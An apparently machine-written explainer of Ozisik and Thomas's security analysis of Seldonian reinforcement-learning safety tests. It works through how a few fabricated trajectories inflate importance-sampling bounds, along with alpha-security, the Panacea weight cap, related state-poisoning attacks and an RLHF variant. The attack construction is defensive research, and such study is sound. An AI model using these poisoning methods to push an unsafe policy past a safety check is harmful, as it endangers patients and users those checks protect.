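# Ozisik and Thomas's security analysis of Seldonian algorithms against corrupted training data

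## How a Seldonian safety test decides whether to accept a new policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It learns a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Researchers have proposed learned policies for insulin dosing and sepsis treatment, where replacing the current policy with a worse one could injure people. A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm that keeps the probability of undesirable behavior below a level the user sets. Many do this with a safety test, a statistical check that a new policy must pass before it replaces the current one.

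In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) examined how much this guarantee depends on accurate data. They found that a few fabricated records, or just one in one version of the test, can make the test accept a policy worse than the current one. They defined α-security to measure this vulnerability and proposed an algorithm, Panacea, to limit it. It is hard to see why so few records are enough without knowing how the test evaluates a policy on accurate data.

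### The promise and its origin

Call the data D and the learning algorithm a, so that a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns. The behavior policy, πb, is the policy already in use, and it generated the data. Each episode leaves a trajectory, the record of its states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The promise is then

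Pr(J(a(D)) ≥ J(πb)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is typically 0.05 or 0.01. The data are the only source of randomness in this statement, so it describes the procedure and says nothing about any one policy that comes out of it. If someone could collect fresh data under πb again and again and run the algorithm each time, at most a fraction δ of the runs would end with a policy worse than πb. An algorithm that always returned πb would keep the promise too, as Ozisik and Thomas point out, which is why the practical aim is to return better policies often while still honoring the limit.

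Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) introduced the idea for reinforcement learning in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which let the user choose both a performance floor and the permitted chance of falling below it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) generalized it to machine learning as a whole in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. Their constraint is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where g is any measure of undesirable behavior the user defines. The promise above is the special case g(π) = J(πb) − J(π). The framework was meant to move the burden of ensuring good behavior from the user, who may be a doctor with no training in statistics, to the designer of the algorithm.

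Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In the UMass Amherst press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics required certainty, which left robots paralyzed, whereas Seldon reasoned about safety using probabilities.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) included a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The framework's designers acknowledge that it does not give machines human values or protect against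 harms the user did not think to specify. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which develops a rival kind of guarantee, adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained.

### From data to decision

The algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to search for a single promising policy, called the candidate. It then uses the other part, called the safety data, to run the safety test on only that candidate.

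The data are split because of the multiple comparisons problem. If an algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, each test could wrongly pass a bad policy with probability up to δ, so the whole procedure could err with probability up to 2δ. A realistic search considers far more than two policies. With twenty policies and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate would be 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. Reserving data for a single test of one policy avoids this problem. In their 2015 experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of the trajectories for the search and the rest for the test.

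The search can use any method because the guarantee does not depend on it. A good search, however, looks for a policy that will perform well and is also likely to pass the safety test. In the *Seldonian Toolkit*, a software package that implements the procedure (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm returns the candidate if the test gives enough confidence and otherwise reports "No Solution Found." In Ozisik and Thomas's formulation, the algorithm instead returns the old policy, πb, if the candidate fails.

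The test takes the candidate policy (now called the evaluation policy, or πe), the safety data, and the value of J(πb). Ozisik and Thomas treat J(πb) as known, whereas earlier work had the user supply a figure, such as a cautious upper estimate. The test computes a lower confidence bound on J(πe) and accepts πe only if that bound is at least J(πb).

### Judging one policy by another's data

The safety data come from πb, yet the question concerns πe, which nobody has run. Importance sampling bridges the gap by reweighting the trajectories. The importance weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor for each time step:

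w = ∏ₜ πe(Sₜ, Aₜ) / πb(Sₜ, Aₜ).

Each factor is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy (πe) divided by its probability under the old one (πb). The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel and the test needs no model of the patient or the road. Thomas (2015) explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that some trajectories are rarer under πb than under πe, so they need a larger weight to compensate.

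Ordinary importance sampling (IS) multiplies each return by its weight and averages the results. The IS estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals J(πe) on average, as long as πe never takes an action that πb would never take.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows the arithmetic. An episode has two steps, each either left or right. πb chooses each direction with probability 0.5, while πe goes right with probability 0.8. The return is the fraction of steps that go right. Each step right contributes a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each step left contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

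| Actions | Importance weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 1 | 2.56 |
| right, left | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| left, right | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| left, left | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Under πb the four trajectories are equally likely, so J(πb) = 0.5. The expected weighted return is (2.56 + 0.32 + 0.32 + 0)/4 = 0.8, which equals J(πe). Real samples are less even. If the data contain right-right twice and left-right once, the IS estimate is (2.56 + 2.56 + 0.32)/3 ≈ 1.81, although no policy can earn more than 1.

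Weighted importance sampling, or WIS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. For the same three trajectories it gives 5.44/(2.56 + 2.56 + 0.64) ≈ 0.94. A WIS estimate is a weighted average of returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which reflects πb and not πe. The bias shrinks with more data, and Ozisik and Thomas note that safety tests are more likely to use WIS because it works better in practice and needs less data.

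### The lower bound

An estimate can be high by luck, so the test subtracts a margin. Ozisik and Thomas concentrate on the margin from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, all lie between 0 and b, and share the expected value μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

μ ≥ (mean of the Xᵢ) − b√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

Here the Xᵢ are the weighted returns and μ is J(πe). For n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and b = 1, the logarithm of 20 is 2.996, and dividing it by 3,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.032. If J(πb) = 0.5, the new policy would need an estimate of at least 0.532 to pass the test.

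If πe is worse than πb, it passes the test only if its lower bound is at least J(πb), and therefore above the true J(πe). The inequality bounds the probability of this by δ, which proves the promise.

For IS, b has to be the largest weight any trajectory could have, because the largest return is 1. The usual way to find it is to take the largest ratio possible at a single step and raise it to the power of the number of steps. In the two-step example that is 1.6² = 2.56, so 1,500 trajectories carry a penalty of 0.081, and a typical estimate of 0.8 still passes easily. Stretch the same example to ten steps and b becomes 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110. The penalty rises to about 3.5, and the lower bound falls to roughly −2.7 for a policy that is plainly better. Bringing the penalty down to 0.1 would take some 1.8 million trajectories. (These figures, too, are an illustration and not results from the paper.)

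Thomas's dissertation gives a more extreme example, using a grid-world, a simple navigation task, with four actions and episodes of 100 steps. The upper bound on the weighted return was about 8.9 × 10⁵⁹, but the largest weighted return among 500,000 simulated trajectories was 68. Their average matched the true value of 0.900 to three decimal places, yet the range of possible returns was so large that most standard inequalities were useless.

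With WIS, Ozisik and Thomas set b to 1, and the penalty stays at 0.032 however long the episodes run. The inequality does not strictly justify this penalty, because it requires independent terms and WIS divides every term by the sum of all the weights. In the three-trajectory sample, each right-right trajectory contributes a term of 3 × 2.56/5.76 ≈ 1.33 to the average. If the left-right trajectory is replaced with left-left, that term becomes 3 × 2.56/5.28 ≈ 1.45, even though the right-right trajectory is unchanged. A smaller problem is that the inequality requires a bound on every term, and a single term can exceed 1 even though the average cannot.

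Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge the dependence, so they do not count WIS tests as strictly satisfying the promise. The 2019 *Science* paper calls algorithms that rest on reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian", and a WIS test fits that description.

### The assumption that the data are genuine

This reasoning assumes that every trajectory came from πb. The denominator of each weight is the probability that πb would take the recorded action, and the test calculates that probability from the record alone. A record of right-right with a return of 1 therefore receives the weight 2.56 even if nobody ran the episode. The weighted return of a fabricated record is not a random draw with expected value J(πe), so the inequality does not apply to an average that includes it.

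Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes between collecting the data and using the policy. That warning concerns true records that have gone out of date, not the false records that Ozisik and Thomas study.

Ozisik and Thomas give several reasons to expect false records. Researchers who applied reinforcement learning to sepsis trained on data derived from doctors' handwritten notes, and in a busy intensive care unit, notes go missing or are so poorly written that software struggles to parse them. The resulting errors can be minor, like a wrong height, or serious, like the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name. A misconfigured insulin pump could record bad data for a whole morning, and a self-driving car's sensors may fail temporarily in severe weather. People can also corrupt data deliberately. Petit and colleagues attacked the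 cameras and sensors of self-driving cars in a laboratory and showed that this could endanger passengers.

Most data corruption is accidental, but Ozisik and Thomas model it as the work of an attacker who wants a worse policy to pass the safety test. They reason that a test that withstands the worst k records anyone could add will also withstand k records corrupted by chance.

### The same design in language models

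Researchers have since applied the design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) built a safety test on such preference data. It guarantees that the chance of returning a policy worse than the initial one is at most δ.

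Another 2025 method, High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), applies the test to harmfulness. It uses two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. The constraint is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the model's responses is at most a threshold τ. Candidate selection maximizes the reward under a pessimistic version of this constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. The safety test then averages the cost scores on held-out data, without importance weights, and uses Student's t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on the expected cost. It returns the model only if this bound is at most τ.

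The experiments used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials on the smallest, with δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. This is decent but limited evidence, since a method with a 10% failure rate would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the trials did not show the test rejecting an unsafe one. HC-RLHF met all five cost thresholds, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without such a guarantee, missed the two strictest, though each threshold had only one trial. GPT-4o mini rated HC-RLHF's responses more helpful in 55% of comparisons on the Llama model and Safe RLHF's in 30%.

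The guarantee assumes that the held-out cost estimates are independent draws from one distribution, that their average is normally distributed, and that users' prompts after deployment resemble those in the data. HC-RLHF's developers concede that prompts may change over time, or that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The constraint also applies to the cost assigned by the learned model, not to actual harm. If mislabeled comparisons led the cost model to underrate some harm, the measured cost would be lower, and the test could pass a harmful model even if it were calculated correctly.

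## Measuring how far fabricated data can move the test

To measure how much bad data a safety test can withstand, Ozisik and Thomas imagine an attacker who adds k fabricated trajectories to the n genuine ones in the safety data. The attacker knows everything the test uses: both policies, J(πb), the dataset, δ, the concentration inequality, and whether the test uses IS or WIS. The attacker can write the fabricated trajectories without running anything in the real environment. The analysis covers only additions, because altering k existing trajectories would mean deleting them and then choosing what to add in their place, which raises the same question.

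An attacker could get a good policy rejected by lowering its estimate, or a bad policy accepted by raising its estimate. Ozisik and Thomas study only the second attack. When the test rejects a good policy, the algorithm keeps πb and the promise still holds, although patients may miss out on a better treatment.

A guarantee against this attacker also covers accidental errors if k includes all the bad records. However, the resulting figure may greatly overstate the harm that accidental errors cause.

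### What α-security promises

The definition of α-security rests on three assumptions:

1. The new policy really is worse: J(πe) < J(πb).
2. πe never takes an action that πb would never take, so no importance weight involves division by zero.
3. The test is safe on genuine data, meaning it accepts such a policy with probability below δ.

Under these assumptions, a test is secure with constant α if, for every attack that adds k trajectories,

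Pr(the test accepts πe on the corrupted data at threshold J(πb) + α) < δ.

Whatever data the attacker adds, a policy worse than πb clears the raised threshold with probability less than δ. A smaller α means a more robust test.

The guarantee applies to the raised threshold, but an ordinary safety test uses J(πb). Suppose no attack can raise the lower bound by more than α. If the bound on corrupted data reaches J(πb), the bound on the genuine data alone must be at least J(πb) − α. The genuine bound exceeds J(πe) with probability at most δ, so passing the ordinary test supports only the weaker conclusion that J(πe) ≥ J(πb) − α. With J(πb) = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a policy that passes could have a true value of 0.4.

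WIS tests do not satisfy the third assumption, because their terms are not independent. For these tests, Ozisik and Thomas define quasi-α-security, which drops that assumption. It requires that, under any attack, the test be no more likely to accept πe at J(πb) + α than it is to accept πe at J(πb) on genuine data. Raising the threshold by α thus offsets any increase in the probability of acceptance that the attacker can cause. Quasi-α-security does not guarantee that the error rate on genuine data is below δ, so an unreliable test can still satisfy it.

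Every test is secure if α is infinite, because nothing would ever pass. The useful value is the smallest α for which the test is secure, which the paper calls α*.

### The most damaging trajectory

Finding α* starts with finding the best attack. If the attacker adds k copies of a trajectory with weight w and return g, the IS lower bound becomes

(sum of genuine weighted returns + k·w·g)/(n + k) − b√(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)).

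The two policies and the episode length fix b in advance, so the attacker cannot change it. A higher weight or a higher return can only raise the first term.

WIS needs more care because w also appears in the denominator:

(sum of genuine weighted returns + k·w·g)/(sum of genuine weights + k·w).

A higher return still raises the estimate. A higher weight pulls the estimate toward g, which helps the attacker only if g is above the genuine average. No average can exceed 1, so with g = 1 extra weight never lowers the estimate. In the doctoral dissertation *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild*, Ozisik (2021) proves both results by differentiating the bounds. The best attack is therefore k copies of one trajectory with return 1 and the largest possible weight, i*.

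To build that trajectory, the attacker finds the state and action with the largest ratio r of πe's probability to πb's and repeats them for all τ steps. The resulting weight, i* = r^τ, is also the value of b in the IS test. A ratio of 2 gives a weight of 32 after five steps, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty. The weight can grow this large even if the two policies differ sharply in only one state.

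Such a record may describe something impossible, like a patient whose condition never changes. Ozisik and Thomas argue that a practitioner who does not know how the environment behaves still cannot tell a fake trajectory from a rare one, and that rare events are too important to discard. They acknowledge that expert knowledge could rule out some trajectories in some fields. Exact duplicates would also be easy to spot, though an attacker could vary the copies slightly with little effort.

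### How far the bound can move

Adding records helps the attacker in another way. The test now counts n + k trajectories, so it subtracts a smaller margin for luck. Write the reduction as

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)).

For IS, suppose the genuine weighted returns average M. The k copies raise the average by k(i* − M)/(n + k), which is largest when M = 0. The margin is proportional to i*, so it shrinks by i*·ε. The total is the exposure, α′:

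α′ (IS) = i*(ε + k/(n + k)).

For WIS, let W be the sum of the genuine weights and M the genuine estimate. The estimate rises by k·i*(1 − M)/(W + k·i*), which is largest when M = 0 and W is as small as possible. Ozisik sets every genuine weight to zero except one, which takes the minimum weight i_min. The margin shrinks by ε alone, since WIS uses b = 1. This gives

α′ (WIS) = ε + k·i*/(i_min + k·i*).

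Both formulas are upper bounds on α*. Computing α* exactly would require knowing the worst dataset that πb could produce, which depends on the unknown environment. Ozisik and Thomas instead use the worst dataset that any policy could produce. The maximum over this larger collection cannot be smaller, so a test with α ≥ α′ is secure (or quasi-secure, for WIS), but a smaller α might be enough. The WIS formula is also somewhat loose because the other genuine weights cannot be zero unless i_min, the smallest weight the policies allow, is zero too.

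In an example that is not in the paper, n = 1,500, k = 1, δ = 0.05 and the largest per-step ratio is 2 over ten steps, so i* = 1,024. The two square roots are 0.0316003 and 0.0315897, which makes ε about 0.0000105. Adding 1/1,501, or 0.0006662, gives 0.0006768, and multiplying by 1,024 gives α′ ≈ 0.69. So a single fabricated record in 1,501 can raise the IS lower bound by more than two-thirds of the range of returns.

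If J(πb) = 0.5, passing the ordinary test supports only J(πe) ≥ −0.19, which is true of every policy. Raising the threshold to compensate would not help, because it would have to be 1.19, and no policy can have an expected return that high.

The next table repeats the calculation for other episode lengths, taking i_min to be close to zero.

| Steps | Largest weight i* | α′ for IS | α′ for WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
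| 5 | 32 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 710 | 1.00 |

Ozisik and Thomas write that α′ is much smaller for WIS than for IS. With these values of n, k and δ, this is true only when i* exceeds about 1,478. In shorter episodes, α′ is smaller for IS.

More genuine data makes IS less vulnerable. In the ten-step example, about 20,600 genuine trajectories would bring its α′ down to 0.05, but they would barely change α′ for WIS, because n appears in that formula only through the tiny ε. A more cautious new policy also lowers α′ for IS. With a largest ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, ten steps give i* ≈ 58 and α′ ≈ 0.04. The paper suggests comparing α′ for two candidate policies to choose between them before testing either.

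A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked whether any α of 1 or more was pointless, since expected returns lie between 0 and 1. Such an α is useless as a security guarantee, and the published paper treats this as the finding. An α′ of 1 or more means an attacker can make the worst possible policy look like the best.

### Why a smaller α′ does not make WIS safer

α′ measures how far an attacker can push the lower bound. It does not measure how far the bound has to go before a bad policy passes, and on that count IS and WIS differ enormously.

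In the twenty-step case, again as an illustration, suppose J(πb) = 0.5, J(πe) = 0.4, and both methods estimate J(πe) correctly from the genuine data. The IS margin is 1,048,576 × 0.0316, so the lower bound starts at about −33,135. One fabricated trajectory raises it by 710, to about −32,425, and the test still rejects πe. The WIS bound starts at 0.4 − 0.032 = 0.368. If the genuine weights sum to about 1,500, their expected total, the same fabricated trajectory raises the estimate to 0.999 and the bound to 0.97, so the test wrongly accepts πe.

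IS resists this attack only because its margin is so large that it would reject almost any policy, good or bad. WIS is useful on genuine data because its bound is close to the true value, but this also means that a small increase in the bound is enough for a bad policy to pass. For this reason, Ozisik and Thomas warn against ranking the methods by α′. In their experiments, a bad policy passed the WIS test after one fabricated trajectory and the IS test after 49.

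### Objections to the scope

The NeurIPS reviewers supported publication, but several thought the scope was narrow. One found it odd that Ozisik and Thomas did not consider attacks on the data used to choose πe. They argue in the paper that the safety test is what enforces the guarantee. Corrupting the data used to choose πe could make bad candidates more common, but α-security already assumes that the candidate is bad, so the definition would not change.

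That is a good defense of the definition but a weaker one of the resulting number, because α′ depends on i*, which depends on πe. Someone who can influence the search could steer it toward a policy that differs sharply from πb in a single state, and the later attack on the safety data would then do far more damage. A user who recomputes α′ for each candidate would at least see the increase.

The same reviewer pointed to algorithms that offer similar guarantees without a safety test, including methods by Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016) and by Laroche and colleagues (2019), and guessed that they would be "not robust at all." Ozisik and Thomas say that methods that build a model of the environment need different assumptions and a different attacker. They suggest that α-security could be used to study these methods, but do not do so themselves. They do claim that their results apply wherever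 someone computes a confidence interval around importance sampling estimates, and that their approach extends to other inequalities such as Bernstein's.

Another reviewer objected that Ozisik and Thomas present the attack as a stand-in for real data problems without showing how much worse it is. They argue in the paper that errors in intensive-care records can be serious, so assuming only minor ones would be reckless. This justifies preparing for severe errors but doesn't establish how much worse the attack is than real errors. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance and asked for a clearer account of the scope.

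### Small changes to genuine records

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods*, studied a less conspicuous attack on a wider set of methods. Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's value from another policy's data, as the safety test does. Their attacker changes a limited share of the individual steps in genuine trajectories rather than inventing new ones, and can push the estimate up or down. Each change must stay within a fixed size so that it does not look abnormal.

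Finding the best set of steps to change is computationally infeasible, so Lobo and colleagues approximate it. They calculate how strongly the estimate responds to a small change in each step, select the most influential steps, and shift each in the direction that increases the error most. In the experiments they altered only the recorded states. This still harms the importance sampling methods, because the evaluator does not know πb and has to estimate it from the data. Altered states distort the estimate of πb and every weight that depends on it.

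Ozisik and Thomas attacked five estimators. WIS and two "per-decision" variants, which weight each reward separately, use importance sampling. The fourth, Bellman residual minimization, fits a function that predicts future rewards, and the fifth, weighted doubly robust estimation, combines such a function with importance weights. They ran the tests on simulated cancer and HIV treatment, a grid-world and two standard control problems, with ten datasets for each.

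Changing 3% to 5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% in the HIV task and 100% in Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley. In one HIV comparison with 5% of the steps altered, the error was 334% for Bellman residual minimization and 118% for the doubly robust method, but less than 0.01% for WIS. When πb acted more randomly, the doubly robust error rose to 1,489%. The Mountain Car attack raised the estimate, while the HIV attack lowered it, which corresponds to rejecting good policies, a problem Ozisik and Thomas leave aside.

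WIS was usually among the most resilient methods. Its error stayed below 1% in four of the five tasks, though it reached 100% in Mountain Car. Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the sum of the weights limits the influence of any one data point. But resilience to small changes in recorded states is no evidence of resilience to fabricated trajectories, one of which can defeat a WIS safety test. A small change to a state leaves the rewards unchanged and has a limited effect on the weights, whereas a fabricated trajectory can have both the maximum return and a weight larger than all the genuine weights combined.

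The experiments also bear on the reviewer's question about realistic errors. When Lobo and colleagues changed random steps in random directions, within the same limits, the resulting errors were small compared with those from the targeted attack. Mild accidental noise may therefore do much less damage than a worst-case analysis implies. However, they did not simulate errors as large as a chart filed under the wrong patient's name.

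Filtering out the altered steps was difficult. With the doubly robust method, one standard anomaly detector caught every altered step in the cancer data, but it also flagged 26% of the genuine steps there and 90% of those in the grid-world. A second detector raised few false alarms but caught at most 8% of the altered steps in the cancer, HIV and grid-world data.

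## Limiting the damage by capping importance weights

Filtering out bad records is unreliable. Panacea, the algorithm that Ozisik and Thomas propose, instead keeps every trajectory and limits how much any one of them can count.

### The procedure

Panacea needs two numbers from the user on top of the ordinary inputs to a safety test.

1. The user sets k, an upper limit on the number of fabricated trajectories in the safety data. The rest count as genuine, which fixes n.
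2. The user sets α, the largest increase in the lower bound that k fabricated trajectories should be able to cause.
3. Panacea computes a cap, the clipping weight c.
4. It replaces every importance weight above c with c and leaves the others alone.
5. The safety test runs as usual on the capped weights. For IS, the largest possible weighted return, b, is now c.

The formulas for c come from the exposure formulas for α′. Once the cap is in place, a fabricated record can have a weight of at most c, however extreme its actions. Ozisik and Thomas therefore put c where the largest weight i* used to be, set the result equal to α, and solve for c:

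c (IS) = α / (ε + k/(n + k))

c (WIS) = i_min(α − ε) / (k(1 − α + ε)).

As before, ε is the small reduction in the margin from counting k extra records, and i_min is the smallest weight the two policies allow. If the user picks an α larger than α′, c is above i* and the cap changes nothing.

With IS, capping keeps the lower bound valid on genuine data. Returns are never negative, so reducing a weight can't increase a weighted return. The expected capped return may therefore underestimate J(πe) but can't exceed it, so any lower bound on the expected capped return is also a lower bound on J(πe).

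A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what would happen if the attacker knew about Panacea. The best attack stays the same, because the lower bound still rises with the weight and the return of the added records. A record with a return of 1 and a weight of c or more does the most damage possible, and c already allows for k such records. However, the attack becomes somewhat easier to hide, because a weight of c is now enough and the fabricated episode no longer has to repeat the action with the largest importance ratio at every step.

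### What the cap costs an IS test

Suppose up to 49 of 1,549 trajectories may be fabricated, so n = 1,500 and k = 49, with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. (From here on, calculations are illustrations that do not appear in the paper, except where the text names a source.) The two square roots in ε are 0.0316 and 0.0311, so ε is about 0.0005. Adding 49/1,549, or 0.0316, gives 0.0321, so c = 0.1/0.0321 ≈ 3.11.

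The test subtracts a margin of 3.11 × 0.0311 ≈ 0.097, so the capped estimate must exceed J(πb) by about 0.1. To be confident that πe is no worse than πb, and not just within α of it, the user must also raise the threshold by α, so the estimate must exceed J(πb) by about 0.2.

The cap also lowers the estimate. In the earlier left-right example, J(πb) = 0.5 and J(πe) = 0.8 for any number of steps. The table gives the typical result when all 1,549 trajectories are genuine and the user caps the weights as a precaution.

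| Steps | Largest weight | Estimate after capping | Lower bound, no cap | Lower bound, c = 3.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.35 | −2.62 | 0.25 |

With two steps, no weight reaches the cap. With four, the ordinary test accepts the better policy, but Panacea narrowly rejects it. With ten, capping shrinks the margin from 3.4 to 0.1 but also cuts the estimate by more than half, so the policy still fails. No other cap would let the policy pass with this much data, because even the best one, about 6.9, gives a lower bound of only 0.30.

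There is also a floor on α. If no weight exceeds c, the capped estimate cannot exceed c times the average return in the data:

(1/(n + k)) Σ min(wᵢ, c)·gᵢ ≤ c × (average return).

The data came from πb, so their average return is close to J(πb). With c = 1, a policy can pass only if that average exceeds J(πb) by the full margin of 0.031. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, the probability of this on genuine data is at most 5% for any πe, and a smaller c makes it even less likely. A useful cap must therefore be greater than 1, which means α must be greater than ε + k/(n + k), roughly the share of records the user suspects. A user who suspects 155 of the 1,549 trajectories, about 10%, and chooses α = 0.1 gets a cap of 0.98 and a test that almost no policy can pass.

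### Why capped WIS stops comparing policies

The WIS formula has a more basic problem. Rearranging it shows that c is at or below i_min whenever

α − ε ≤ k/(k + 1).

This covers every α up to 0.5 for one fabricated record and every α up to 0.98 for 49. Those ranges include nearly all the values anyone would want.

No genuine weight is smaller than i_min, so a cap at or below i_min gives every trajectory the same weight, c. The WIS estimate is then Σ c·gᵢ / Σ c. The c cancels, leaving the plain average of the returns, which doesn't include either policy's probabilities. On genuine data this average estimates J(πb), so the test in effect checks whether πb beats itself by 0.03. It passes πe at most 5% of the time, whether πe is excellent or terrible, so a user could get the same protection by never changing the policy.

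This is a deduction from the published formula, and Ozisik and Thomas do not mention it. Their experiments on the diabetes task are consistent with it, since the bad policy passed the capped WIS test at k = 65 with both α = 0.01 and α = 0.5.

The proofs in Ozisik's dissertation confirm the formula, but there is a gap. They reuse the worst case behind α′, where only one genuine weight is above zero and it equals i_min. The attack can then move the bound by ε + kc/(i_min + kc), and setting this equal to α gives the published c. But the calculation leaves the one genuine weight at i_min after capping, which is impossible if c is below i_min. When every weight equals c, the largest possible shift is ε + k/(n + k), regardless of α. With 49 fabricated records in 1,549, that is 0.032, so a user who asks for α = 0.1 gets more protection than requested, but one who asks for α = 0.01 gets less. The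 proof therefore fails for any α below ε + k/(n + k). The IS proof does not have this gap.

The formula also fails if πe never takes some action that πb sometimes takes. In that case i_min can be zero, which makes c zero and the WIS estimate zero divided by zero.

The cap is so low because the derivation must allow for genuine weights that add up to only i_min, though they would normally add up to about n. If they could be relied on to sum to 1,500 even after capping, α = 0.1 and k = 49 would permit a cap of about 3.4. The published formula instead uses i_min, which is about 0.0001 in the ten-step example. Even with a single fabricated record, the cap c would then reach 1 only at an α of about 0.9999, which gives no protection.

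### Choosing k and α

With IS, it is easy to misjudge how the two settings interact. The next table keeps α at 0.1 and the total at 1,549 trajectories, and assumes some weights are large enough for the cap to reduce them.

| Suspected records (k) | Cap (c) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 0.47 |
| 49 | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| 155 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

A user who suspects only one bad record gets a margin that practically no policy can overcome, because the α of 0.1 allows each record far more influence than necessary and the margin grows with the cap. Setting α to 0.002 would lower the cap to about 3 and the margin to about 0.095, and would also strengthen the guarantee. It seems more sensible to choose a cap with a tolerable margin and then calculate the α it provides, c(ε + k/(n + k)).

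Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing α on what experts know about the range of performance in the field, especially the gap between good and bad policies. They suggest basing k on the known error rates of data pipelines, such as those that use well-known language-processing or computer-vision models. One reviewer doubted that a realistic and tight limit on k would be available in every field.

An error rate is an average, though, and Panacea needs an upper limit, k, on the number of bad trajectories. If 2% of records are bad, 1,549 trajectories will contain about 31 bad ones. If the errors are independent, k = 49 would be too low about once in a thousand datasets. But errors often come in clusters, as with the misconfigured insulin pump, and a pipeline's past error rate doesn't predict what a deliberate attacker will do.

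If k is set too low, the IS guarantee weakens in proportion. With the cap at 3.11 and 98 fabricated records instead of 49, the possible shift doubles to 0.2. If the user had planned for one bad record with α = 0.1, the cap would be 153, and 49 bad records could move the bound by 4.9. Overestimating k is safe, but the user must then accept either a larger α or a lower cap.

The overall share of corrupted records can also understate the problem when a guarantee concerns one group of people, as with the fairness constraints that Seldonian methods can enforce on loan approvals. If a test averages over a minority group with 150 genuine records, and all 49 fabricated records are labeled as coming from that group, the corrupted share in that test is 25%, compared with 3% overall.

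### When nobody knows how much is corrupted

It would be better to estimate k from the data. Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an unknown share of the observations comes from an arbitrary source, with discouraging results. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes. If 10% of the outcomes are yes, the true rate may be 10%, or it may be zero and every yes an outlier. If 10% corruption is possible, a valid confidence interval has to include both rates, so it is at least 10 percentage points wide however large the sample. The same ambiguity arises in a safety test on episodes that either succeed or fail.

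The outlook is only somewhat better for measurements that follow a bell curve. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, proved that if the corrupted share q is known, the best interval for the mean has a width of order 1/√n + q. If q is unknown but at most 5%, the width is of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/q)). This holds even when the data are clean, because the statistician cannot be sure that they are. Leaving out constants, 1,500 clean observations give a width of about 0.026 if q is known and 0.37 if it is not. Halving the width of 0.37 would take 1,500⁴ observations.

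*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) shows that the best interval is still polynomially wider when the corrupted share is unknown, even against a weaker adversary that can shift the underlying values but not the random measurement noise. If the noise level is also unknown, the width shrinks no faster than n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), which extends the problem to many dimensions, explains that the difficulty arises because the size of an estimate's error depends on the corrupted share, even though making a good estimate may not require knowing that share.

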